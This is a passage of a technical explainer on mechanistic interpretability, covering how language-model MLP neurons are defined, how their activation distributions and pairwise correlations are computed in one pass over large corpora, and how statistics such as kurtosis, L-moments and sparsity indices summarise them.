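# Activation distributions and correlations of neurons in language models

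## What a neuron is and what its activations record

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. For each piece, tens or hundreds of thousands of units inside the network, called neurons, each produce a number. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs, collect these numbers over millions of words to measure how often each neuron is active, how large its values get, and which neurons are active on the same words. They need only the model and a lot of text, without labels or a second model.

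### From text to a neuron's value

The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding (768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, a much-studied model from 2019). The vector then goes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which many papers call a feed-forward block. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector is the original embedding plus everything the earlier blocks added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

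Attention blocks move information between tokens. The MLP block handles each token separately, and the neurons are in it. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the block as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at one token, after a normalisation step. $W_{\text{in}}$ has one row per neuron, and there are typically four times as many neurons in a block as there are dimensions in the stream. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear and acts on each coordinate separately. For neuron $j$, the value $z_j = w_{\text{in}}^j \cdot x + b_{\text{in}}^j$ is the pre-activation and $a_j = \sigma(z_j)$ is the activation. Multiplying out the last step gives

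$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j\, w_{\text{out}}^j + b_{\text{out}}$$

So each neuron has one fixed vector, its column of $W_{\text{out}}$, and the activation is the amount of that vector that goes into the stream at this token. That is all an activation records. It carries no information about what later layers do with the addition. (The coordinates of the stream itself are residual dimensions, not neurons, and the difference will matter shortly.)

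The simplest choice of $\sigma$ is ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, $z\,\Phi(z)$ with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, which is close to ReLU for inputs far from zero but dips below zero for moderately negative ones. Its minimum is near $z = -0.75$ (Oskin 2026, *Through the Looking Glass*), where the activation is about −0.17. A GELU neuron is therefore almost never at exactly zero, and two different pre-activations can give the same activation. Analysts need to state whether they recorded activations or pre-activations. In one paper, Gurnee and colleagues used activations for correlations and pre-activations for the shape of each neuron's distribution.

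### Gated neurons

Most recent models have a different MLP block. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested versions in which each neuron computes two linear values from the stream, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the two. In the version called SwiGLU the activation is

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

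This design uses three weight matrices instead of the older block's two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer by a third (from 3,072 to 2,048) to keep the parameter count equal. Held-out log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636. He had no explanation for the gain and attributed it to "divine benevolence". The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families later adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), and Google's Gemma models use a close variant with GELU in the gate.

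The main change for anyone reading a gated neuron's activations is that they can be large and negative. If the gate pre-activation is 3, Swish gives about 2.86. The activation is then about 5.7 if the second linear value is 2, and about −5.7 if it is −2. Both are strong responses, but the first adds the neuron's output vector to the stream and the second subtracts it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, also note that flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ doesn't change what the neuron does. It does reverse the sign of the neuron's recorded activations and of its correlation with every other neuron. Whether two gated neurons correlate at +0.6 or −0.6 is therefore partly an accident of training, and interpreting the sign requires looking at their output vectors too. Oskin found that in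 gated models nearly half of the components carrying a prediction have negative activations, which a firing rate that counts only values above zero would miss.

### The token-by-neuron table

Recording every activation as the model processes a text produces a table with one row per token and one column per neuron. The table below is an invented example for three ungated neurons.

| Token | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
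| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| We | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| and | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| reached | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rome | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One column gives a distribution. Neuron A is at zero on four tokens of six, has a mean of 1, and has a long upper tail (if six numbers can have a tail). Two columns give a correlation. The Pearson correlation is the covariance of the columns divided by the product of their standard deviations, which comes to

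$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(b_t-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t (b_t-\bar b)^2}}$$

Subtracting A's mean leaves deviations of −1, −1, 3, −1, −1 and 1, whose squares sum to 14. B's mean is 0.5 and its deviations are half of A's, so their squares sum to 3.5 and their products with A's deviations sum to 7. A and B therefore correlate at $r = 7/\sqrt{14 \times 3.5} = 1$. C's deviations are 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Their squares sum to 1.5 and their products with A's deviations sum to −3, so A and C correlate at $r = -3/\sqrt{14 \times 1.5} \approx -0.65$.

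B's values are half of A's, and their correlation is exactly 1. This independence from scale is useful because the size of an activation is partly arbitrary. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output vector doubles every entry in its column but leaves the model's output unchanged. A and C are never active on the same token, but their correlation is only −0.65. A correlation of −1 would require C to fall in a straight line as A rises, and C is zero both on "left", where A is also zero, and on "Paris", where A is at its maximum. Neurons that are inactive on most tokens can have a modest negative correlation even if they are never active together.

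Real tables are much bigger. Gurnee and colleagues computed correlations over 100 million tokens for GPT2-medium, which has 98,304 neurons, so the table for that model would have nearly ten trillion entries.

### Why a single neuron might mean something

Neuron A looks like a detector of city names. To be one, it would have to behave like the example neuron for "blue" in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field. That neuron's activation is large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and changing it by hand pushes the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. There's no obvious reason to expect neurons like this, because the information in a layer is a vector, which can be written in any set of coordinates, and the ones the programmers happened to use need not correspond to concepts.

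The nonlinear function is usually what distinguishes a neuron's axis from other directions in the hidden layer. For example, if two ReLU neurons have pre-activations (3, −1), ReLU gives (3, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, to (2.83, 1.41), both numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back returns (3, −1). The rotation changed the result, so the axes of the hidden layer are not interchangeable with other axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such axes a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for them. The residual stream has no such function acting on its coordinates. One can rotate the stream, along with every matrix that takes input from it or adds to it, and get the same model with completely different residual dimensions.

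Trained models don't quite match this theory. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual dimensions had extreme values. Rotating the recorded vectors at random made the heavy tails disappear, so the extreme values were aligned with the axes. They then trained models with random rotations inserted between the stream and the layers. Those models learned equally well and had no heavy tails in the stream, which suggests that the special axes are a by-product of training. They tentatively attribute the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately.

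A privileged basis allows features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. The best recent evidence that the neuron axes matter comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that accounts for its choice between singular and plural verbs. The set was about 100 times smaller when the units were neuron activations than when they were coordinates of the MLP block's output, which are the same activations multiplied by $W_{\text{out}}$. With a better method for ranking the units, about 200 neurons were enough. In a separate test on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", rescaling one neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most examples.

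### Why it often does not

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, show one neuron that is active on French text and another that is active on six short word sequences with nothing evident in common. The French neuron is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to a single feature, and the other is polysemantic. (A feature here is a property of the text that most people would recognise. The field has no agreed definition, and how many features a neuron responds to depends on what one is willing to count as one.)

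The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction spread over several neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) starts from the pigeonhole argument that if features outnumber neurons, they can't each have their own neuron. The model's ability to tell the features apart depends on their being rare.

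The toy-models paper trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature has the value 1, a measurement along either neighbour's direction gives $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$, and along the other two $\cos 144° \approx -0.81$. A ReLU removes the negative values, and a small negative bias can remove the 0.31. Filtering gets harder when several features are present together, but two independent features that each appear on 1% of tokens coincide on only one token in 10,000. More dimensions also help, because the number of directions that are nearly at right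 angles to each other grows exponentially with the dimension.

These networks were very small and used synthetic data, and the paper states that it's unclear what carries over to real ones. Polysemanticity is an observation about a neuron, while superposition is a hypothesis about the whole representation. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, and features that don't line up with the neuron axes would produce them even if there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Some apparent polysemanticity may also come from how researchers measure it. For example, a neuron that responds to "bank" in both senses may just be responding to the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard scores to words with several meanings, and in about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated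 a flagged neuron, the two inputs shared a word form.

Researchers still disagree about how much of a problem all this is for studying raw neurons, and Oskin calls the matter unsettled. Many instead use sparse autoencoders and similar tools, which are separate networks trained to re-express the activations as a larger number of cleaner features. Oskin cites earlier work in which neurons did worse than these features on measures of interpretability. Arora and colleagues object that this work tested only neurons selected by the size of their activations and never applied its own attribution method to neurons.

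### Ablation, and the questions to ask of the table

The table shows when neurons are active, but not what effect their activity has. Suppose A and B are in the same layer, B's activation is always half of A's, and B's output vector is −2 times A's. Their columns correlate perfectly, but their contributions cancel at every token, so together they add nothing to the residual stream.

Ablation would reveal this. Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with a value that doesn't depend on the input, running the rest of the model, and seeing what changes in the output. Setting both A and B to zero would not change the output, but ablating either one alone could change it a lot. The common replacement values are zero and the neuron's mean. Setting A to zero changes its activation only at "Paris" and "Rome", whereas setting it to its mean of 1 changes its activation at every token in the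 sentence.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways ablation can do damage. It deletes the information the component carried, and it may also insert false information, as when a constant 1 from neuron A falsely indicates a city. They searched for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces the output of an attention head or a whole MLP block in GPT-2 small. For the median component, this constant did 11% of the damage that zero did and 33% of the damage that the mean did. So most of the damage from zero ablation in these tests came from the inserted value. Single neurons may behave differently, but a large drop in performance after zero ablation is weaker evidence of importance than it appears.

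Ablating 98,304 neurons one at a time is slow and ablating every pair is infeasible, so analysts use the table to decide where to look. They use single columns to choose which neurons to study. A neuron that is inactive on most tokens and occasionally very active is more likely to respond to one specific thing than a neuron whose values form a bell curve. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that recur across separately trained copies of GPT-2 tend to be of the first kind.

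To find which neurons work together, researchers also compare pairs of columns in the table. Superposition makes these comparisons important. If the model spreads a feature over five neurons, each of which also responds to other things, no single column will look like the feature, but the five neurons' activations will tend to rise on the same tokens.

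## Recording activations and computing statistics in one pass

To find neurons whose activations rise on the same tokens, an analyst has to run the model and read each neuron's activation on each token. The full set of activations is usually too large to store, so the program updates its statistics as the model runs and discards the activations. If the analyst forgets a statistic, they have to run the model again, so they make most decisions about what to compute before the run.

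### What to record

In most implementations, the simplest place to read a neuron is the input to $W_{\text{out}}$, which is the activation for both ungated and gated neurons. The pre-activation needs a separate reading, and a gated neuron has two values to read before the product. A summary of one of these values generally can't be computed from a summary of another. For example, the mean of a GELU neuron's pre-activations doesn't determine the mean of its activations. Statistics of single columns take little enough compute and memory to keep for all of these values, but statistics of pairs take too much, so the analyst has to choose which values to compute them for.

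The scale of each neuron's activations is partly arbitrary, so comparing activation sizes across neurons requires a correction. One variant in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki et al., 2025) multiplies each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector. The product measures how much the neuron adds to the residual stream. The length is constant for each neuron, so it only needs to be stored once per neuron.

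Gurnee and colleagues took their 100 million tokens from the test set of the Pile, an 800 GB collection that includes web pages, code and scientific abstracts. They split the tokens into sequences of 512. GPT-2 can process sequences of 1,024, so their statistics cover only the first half of its positions, which matters for the neurons they found whose activation depends on position.

Fewer tokens may be enough for some purposes. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched neurons between two models of about 7 billion parameters using anywhere from 1,000 to 100 million tokens. The set of matches became more stable as the number grew, and they settled on 10 million as a compromise with cost. Rare neurons need more. A neuron that is active on one token in 100,000 is active only about 100 times in 10 million tokens, and those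 100 may come from a handful of documents. (Tokens from one document are not independent, so the effective sample size is smaller than the token count.)

When two models use different tokenizers, the same text is split in different places, so the rows of their tables don't correspond. Dravid and colleagues split the text only where both tokenizers have a boundary, and average each neuron's activations within each piece. Suppose one model has "rewriting" as a single token and the other splits it into "re" and "writing". If a neuron in the second model has activations of 0 and 8 on the two tokens, its value for the word is 4, so averaging lowers some peak activations.

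The statistics should exclude some positions. Programs pad short texts with filler tokens to give every sequence in a batch the same length, and the model produces activations on the filler too. Gurnee and colleagues left out padding, newlines and the marker that opens each sequence. The program has to skip these positions entirely, because setting their activations to zero would give all neurons zeros at the same positions and distort the correlations.

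The first token often produces values far outside the normal range, including the massive activations of the residual stream, and these can make unrelated neurons look correlated. Suppose two unrelated neurons otherwise have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but both have the value 50 on the first token of every 512. The shared spike adds about 4.87 to their covariance and brings each variance to about 5.87, so they correlate at $4.87/5.87 \approx 0.83$. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to the opening marker. If the text has no such marker, an ordinary word in the first position can have the same effect, so it's safer to always drop that position. Dropping newlines is more debatable, since a neuron that responds to paragraph breaks would then look inactive.

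The program should also record which document each token came from. Ye and colleagues pair their table with a function that returns the text and position for any row, so a reader can look up what the model was processing when a neuron was active. The analyst can also use the document labels later to compute reliable error bars by resampling whole documents instead of single tokens.

### The textbook formula and its rounding errors

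At 2 bytes per value, a table of 100 million tokens by GPT2-medium's 98,304 neurons takes about 19.7 TB. (Gurnee and colleagues give 36 petabytes for two models, which looks like a slip for terabytes. Two tables come to 39.3 TB, or 35.8 in binary units of $2^{40}$ bytes.)

They avoided storing it by rewriting the correlation as

$$r = \frac{\sum_t a_t b_t - n\bar a\bar b}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2 - n\bar a^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t b_t^2 - n\bar b^2}}$$

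The program keeps running totals, so it can discard each batch of activations after updating them. For two models, it needs four vectors, which hold each model's means and sums of squares, and one matrix, which holds the sum of products for every pair of neurons.

The formula is algebraically exact, but it can fail badly in floating-point arithmetic. Suppose a column has mean 1,000 and standard deviation 1. The mean of its squares is 1,000,001, and subtracting the squared mean, 1,000,000, should leave a variance of 1. Near one million, 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the computed variance can only be a multiple of 0.0625, and earlier steps add their own rounding errors. An error of one part in a million in the mean shifts its square by 2, twice the true variance, so the result can even be negative. If the program adds the squares one at a time to a 32-bit total, that total stops growing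 after about 17 million tokens, because each new square is then less than half the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers.

*A Closer Look at Variance Implementations in Modern Database Systems* (2015) warns against the one-pass formula because of this cancellation, and notes that subtracting even an approximate mean first can improve accuracy a lot. A short pilot run can provide that mean. Another remedy is to keep the totals in 64-bit numbers, which are about $10^{-10}$ apart near one million. The formula loses very little accuracy for a column whose mean is no larger than its standard deviation, so many neurons need neither remedy. It is likely to be inaccurate for nearly constant neurons and residual dimensions with a large offset.

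Neither remedy helps if the model itself runs at low precision. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values near 1,000 are 4 apart. About 95% of the column in the example would be rounded to exactly 1,000, and no later arithmetic could recover the variation among those values.

### Centred moments and how to merge them

A safer method keeps sums of powers of deviations from the current mean, $M_p = \sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^p$, so that it never subtracts two huge numbers. *Simpler Online Updates for Arbitrary-Order Central Moments* (2015) gives update rules for these sums, along with the statistics that follow from them:

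$$\text{variance} = \frac{M_2}{n}, \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,M_3}{M_2^{3/2}}, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{n\,M_4}{M_2^2}$$

Models process text in batches, so the program needs a rule for combining the sums from batch 1 with those from batch 2. With $n = n_1 + n_2$ and $\delta$ the second mean minus the first, the rule is

$$\bar a = \bar a_1 + \delta\,\frac{n_2}{n}, \qquad M_2 = M_{2,1} + M_{2,2} + \delta^2\,\frac{n_1 n_2}{n}$$

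$$M_3 = M_{3,1} + M_{3,2} + \delta^3\,\frac{n_1 n_2 (n_1 - n_2)}{n^2} + 3\delta\,\frac{n_1 M_{2,2} - n_2 M_{2,1}}{n}$$

$$M_4 = M_{4,1} + M_{4,2} + \delta^4\,\frac{n_1 n_2 (n_1^2 - n_1 n_2 + n_2^2)}{n^3} + 6\delta^2\,\frac{n_1^2 M_{2,2} + n_2^2 M_{2,1}}{n^2} + 4\delta\,\frac{n_1 M_{3,2} - n_2 M_{3,1}}{n}$$

The sum of cross-products $C = \sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(b_t - \bar b)$ follows the same pattern as $M_2$, with one difference of means for each neuron:

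$$C = C_1 + C_2 + \delta_a \delta_b\,\frac{n_1 n_2}{n}$$

We can check that combining batches gives the correct totals with the earlier example sentence, "We left Paris and reached Rome", where neuron A had the values 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 2. If the first two tokens form one batch and the other four form a second, the first batch has mean 0 and $M_2 = 0$, and the second has mean 1.5 and $M_2 = 11$. The correction is $1.5^2 \times 8/6 = 3$, so the total is 14, the same sum of squares as before. For the cross-products of A and B, the second batch contributes 5.5 and the correction is $1.5 \times 0.75 \times 8/6 = 1.5$, so the total is 7, also as before.

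The rule for variance is decades old. According to *Extending Sheldon M. Ross's Method for Efficient Large-Scale Variance Computation* (2024), Pébay, Terriberry, Kolla and Bennett extended it and related formulas in 2016 to weighted data and to moments involving several variables. Merging batches in a tree (pairs first, then pairs of pairs) slows the build-up of rounding error. The study of database systems reports that the relative error then grows with the logarithm of the number of values rather than the number itself.

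Because sums can be merged, the program can keep separate sums for newlines, first tokens or each source of text, and the analyst can decide afterwards which to pool.

### Histograms, quantiles and top examples

Four moments don't determine the shape of a distribution, so a histogram for each neuron is also useful. With 256 bins and 4 bytes per count, the histograms for GPT2-medium take about 100 MB. The bins must stay the same throughout the run, so the analyst chooses their range from a pilot run and adds an open-ended bin at each end for outliers.

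A quantile sketch estimates the median or any other percentile without bins chosen in advance. It keeps a small weighted sample of the values seen so far, and its estimates are usually within a stated error in rank. That error can be too large for neurons that are rarely active. If the sketch is accurate to 0.1% of the ranks and a neuron is active on 0.01% of tokens, all of the neuron's activity falls within the margin of error.

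Finally, the program keeps a list of each neuron's highest activations, with the document and position of each. Dravid and colleagues looked at the top 20 contexts of each neuron. For gated neurons, the list should also include the most negative activations. Capping the entries per document keeps one repetitive web page from filling the whole list. A random sample of moderately high activations is also useful because the top 20 are unusual by definition.

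| What the program keeps for GPT2-medium | Approximate size |
| --- | --- |
| Raw table, 100 million tokens at 2 bytes | 19.7 TB |
| Cross-products with a second model of the same size, 32-bit | 38.7 GB |
| Histograms, 256 bins per neuron | 100 MB |
| Top 20 examples per neuron, 12 bytes each | 24 MB |
| Mean and three centred sums, 64-bit | 3 MB |

### The cost of comparing every pair

Most of the computation goes into the cross-product matrix. If two models have 98,304 neurons each, there are $98{,}304^2 \approx 9.66$ billion pairs of neurons between them. Each pair requires a multiplication and an addition per token, so 100 million tokens take about $1.9 \times 10^{18}$ operations. A processor that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second would need a little over five hours. Running the two models takes about one twelfth as many operations, assuming the usual two operations per parameter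 per token. Within a single model the matrix is symmetric, which halves the work. Gurnee and colleagues compared one model with four others, so they needed the full calculation four times before computing any baseline.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. Dravid and colleagues needed about 30 minutes on eight A100 GPUs to match two models of around 100 million parameters, and about 24 hours for models of around 30 billion. Their largest models have up to about 2 million neurons, and a complete matrix for two models of that size would take 16 TB, nearly as much as the raw table for GPT2-medium.

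Working in blocks solves the memory problem. Comparing one layer of GPT2-medium with one layer of another copy produces a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which takes up 67 MB. After finishing a block, the program can record the best match found so far for each neuron and discard the rest. The number of pairwise operations stays the same, and the models may have to run several times to supply activations for successive blocks.

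Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron's best match in another model is usually at a similar depth, and suggest that studies of larger models could compare only adjacent layers. Comparing each layer of GPT2-medium with only the same layer and its immediate neighbours in the other model leaves 70 of the 576 layer pairs, which reduces the computation by 88%. If a neuron's best match is in a more distant layer, this comparison will miss it and find a worse match or no good one.

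Random projection shortens the columns instead. For each token, the program picks one of, say, 10,000 bins and a random sign, the same for every neuron in both models, and adds each neuron's signed activation to that neuron's total in the bin. This reduces every column from 100 million numbers to 10,000, so the pairwise multiplication takes 10,000 times less computation. If the original columns have mean 0 and unit length, the inner product of two short columns estimates their correlation with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, at least for weakly correlated neurons. But a search for the best of 98,304 candidates tends to select those whose estimates have the largest errors, around 0.04 here, so it's best to use the estimates to make a shortlist and then compute those correlations exactly.

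### How the choice of text changes what a neuron seems to do

All of these statistics describe a neuron on a particular body of text, and they can change with the text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, the best-known demonstration of this problem, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a 2018 Google language model, and looked for patterns in the sentences that gave a unit its highest values. For unit 221, the pattern depended on which of three corpora the sentences came from. They also annotated 25 units on four datasets and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit. An analyst with only one dataset would have seen one pattern and might have taken it for the unit's function.

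The "neurons" in "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" were coordinates of BERT's final hidden state at the [CLS] token, which are residual dimensions rather than MLP neurons. Random directions in the same space were just as prone to the illusion. I think this is the more worrying result, because it means that a coherent set of top examples is weak evidence that an axis is special.

A 2026 experiment on MLP neurons by Dravid and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They chose two neurons in Pythia-6.9B, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, that were both active on JavaScript in the Pile. They used each neuron to select JavaScript functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of code in several programming languages. They scored the selections by F1, which combines the share of selected functions that are JavaScript with the share of JavaScript functions selected, and is 1 for a perfect selection.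 One neuron scored 0.98. The other scored 0.09, compared with 0.06 for a random selection, and its top functions included PHP. This second neuron seems to respond to web-programming syntax in general, which is hard to distinguish from JavaScript in a corpus with little similar code. The neuron that scored 0.98 was a Rosetta neuron (one of a pair of mutual best matches between two models) and the other wasn't, but a test with one neuron of each kind can't show how common either outcome is.

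Summary statistics also depend on the corpus. Suppose a neuron has the value 1 on every JavaScript token and 0 elsewhere. If a fraction $p$ of the tokens are JavaScript, the neuron's kurtosis is $1/(p(1-p)) - 3$, which is about 998 when JavaScript makes up 0.1% of the text and 1 when it makes up half. Someone ranking neurons by kurtosis to find specialised ones would put this neuron near the top on the first corpus and near the bottom on the second.

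Matches between neurons in different models may be less sensitive to the data than descriptions of single neurons are. When Dravid and colleagues matched neurons between two vision models using generated images instead of real ones, they found about 93% as many pairs, and the two sets of pairs overlapped by roughly 0.8, where 1 means the sets are identical. No equivalent test seems to exist for language models, where changing from prose to code is probably a bigger shift than changing from real to generated images.

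An analyst can run the model on several kinds of text and keep separate statistics for each. For GPT2-medium, moments and histograms for ten corpora take about 1 GB, and the merge rule can still produce the pooled figures. Separate cross-product matrices for the ten corpora would take 387 GB, so the analyst may have to limit the correlations to a shortlist of neuron pairs and check whether each pair stays correlated in every corpus.

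## Summarising one neuron's distribution

The run produces moments, a histogram and a list of top examples for every neuron. Inspecting all 98,304 histograms by hand is impractical, so analysts reduce each neuron's distribution to a few numbers and sort the neurons by them. Each number reflects only some properties of the distribution, so the choice of summary largely determines which neurons look interesting.

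### Mean, variance, firing rate and quantiles

The mean activation, multiplied by the neuron's output vector, is the average amount the neuron adds to the residual stream. The variance measures how much that amount varies across tokens. Neither describes the shape of the distribution. For example, a neuron that activates at 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 elsewhere has a variance of 0.99, almost the same as that of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

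The firing rate is the fraction of tokens on which $a_t$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. With $\theta = 0$, a GELU neuron has the same firing rate for activations and pre-activations, because GELU preserves the sign. The firing rate ignores size, so a value of 0.001 counts as much as 10. Hurley and Rickard (2008) raise this objection to counting non-zero values in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, and add that a higher threshold helps with noise but makes the result depend on the threshold. The firing rate also ignores differences among negative values, which can matter. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) found that zeroing only the negative pre-activations of about 1% of neurons was enough to damage a model's grammar. For gated neurons, it's better to count tokens where $|a_t|$ exceeds the threshold.

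The $q$-quantile is the value that a fraction $q$ of the neuron's activations fall at or below. A few extreme tokens barely change it, but it can miss rare activity completely. If a neuron fires on 0.1% of tokens, its 99% quantile is its resting value. For GELU neurons, applying GELU to a positive quantile of the pre-activations gives the corresponding quantile of the activations, which is not true of moments.

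### Skew and kurtosis of an on-off neuron

Skew and kurtosis are the averages of the third and fourth powers of the difference between a neuron's activation and its mean, measured in standard deviations. A token half a standard deviation from the mean adds 0.06 to the kurtosis sum and a token at 10 standard deviations adds 10,000, so kurtosis mostly measures the tails. A Gaussian has skew 0 and kurtosis 3. Gurnee and colleagues found that the pre-activations of most GPT-2 neurons have values close to these. The exceptions were mainly neurons that recur across training runs.

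The JavaScript neuron in the last section was an on-off neuron, with the value 1 on a fraction $p$ of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its mean is $p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. The average fourth power of its deviations is

$$p(1-p)^4 + (1-p)p^4 = p(1-p)\,[1 - 3p(1-p)]$$

and dividing by the squared variance gives

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 3, \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

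The table gives these values for several firing rates, along with three measures explained below.

| Tokens on which the neuron fires | Skew | Kurtosis | L-kurtosis | Hoyer index | Gini index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 21% | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 8.1 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 998 | 0.995 | 0.97 | 0.999 |

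For an on-off neuron with small $p$, kurtosis is about $1/p$, so it mostly restates how rarely the neuron fires. Skew adds no further information, because the kurtosis is always exactly skew squared plus 1, the lowest possible for any distribution with that skew. An on-off neuron that fires on 21% of tokens has the same kurtosis as a Gaussian, although the two histograms look nothing alike.

Gurnee and colleagues expect monosemantic neurons to have high skew and kurtosis, but polysemantic neurons can have them too. A neuron that fires on one feature covering 0.1% of tokens has a kurtosis of 998, and so does a neuron that fires on ten unrelated features covering 0.01% each.

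There is better evidence for computing kurtosis from a neuron's weights, without running any text. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) multiplied each neuron's output vector by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, which gives one number per word in the vocabulary, and took the kurtosis of those numbers. Among neurons that earlier work had identified as each promoting one concept, the median neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. This kurtosis measures how few words the neuron promotes, and it can't be compared with the kurtosis of activations over text.

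A distribution with clear structure can also have low kurtosis. Suppose a neuron's activations are near +1 on code and near −1 on prose, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each peak, and the text is half code and half prose. The distribution's skew is 0 and its kurtosis is about 1.04. This neuron would be at the bottom of a list ranked from highest to lowest kurtosis, so it's worth looking at both ends.

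### Outliers, and measures that resist them

Suppose a neuron's values on a million tokens follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and then one token is replaced by an outlier at 100. The outlier's fourth power is $10^8$, which adds 100 to the average fourth power, and it raises the variance to 1.01. The kurtosis becomes

$$\frac{3 + 100}{1.01^2} \approx 101$$

A single extreme value in a million tokens can make an ordinary neuron look like one that fires on 1% of tokens, raising its skew from 0 to about 0.99 but its standard deviation by only 0.5%. This can happen in practice because the first token of a sequence and some delimiters can produce huge values. As a quick check, the analyst can run the merge rule backwards to remove the stored top examples from the sums, then see whether the kurtosis stays high.

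**Trimmed moments** apply the same idea to all neurons by dropping a fixed fraction of the values at each end. Trimming also shortens a Gaussian's tails, so the reference kurtosis falls from 3 to about 2.66 when 0.5% is dropped at each end. The fraction trimmed has to be well below the firing rate. Trimming 0.5% from a neuron that fires on 0.1% of tokens removes all of its activity and leaves a constant.

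**L-moments** replace powers with weights that depend on rank. If $a_{(1)} \le \dots \le a_{(n)}$ are the sorted values and $u_k = (k-\tfrac12)/n$, then

$$\text{L-kurtosis} \approx \frac{\sum_k a_{(k)}\,(20u_k^3 - 30u_k^2 + 12u_k - 1)}{\sum_k a_{(k)}\,(2u_k - 1)}$$

All the weights lie between −1 and 1, so an outlier counts in proportion to its size instead of its fourth power. A Gaussian has an L-kurtosis of about 0.1226, and the outlier at 100 raises it only to about 0.1228. L-kurtosis can't exceed 1, so it barely differs between a neuron that fires on 1% of tokens and one that fires on 0.1%, but the firing rate can be used to distinguish them.

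**Quantile ratios** are the simplest option. One example is the distance from the median to the 99.9% quantile divided by the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles, which is about 2.3 for a Gaussian. A single outlier has almost no effect on this ratio. But if a ReLU neuron is inactive on more than 75% of tokens, both quartiles are zero and the ratio is undefined, so it works better on pre-activations.

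### Sparsity indices

Sparsity indices measure how concentrated a neuron's activity is in a few tokens. For non-negative activations, the three most common are

$$\text{Treves–Rolls} = \frac{\left(\frac1n\sum_t a_t\right)^2}{\frac1n\sum_t a_t^2}, \qquad \text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt n - \sum_t a_t\big/\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}}{\sqrt n - 1}$$

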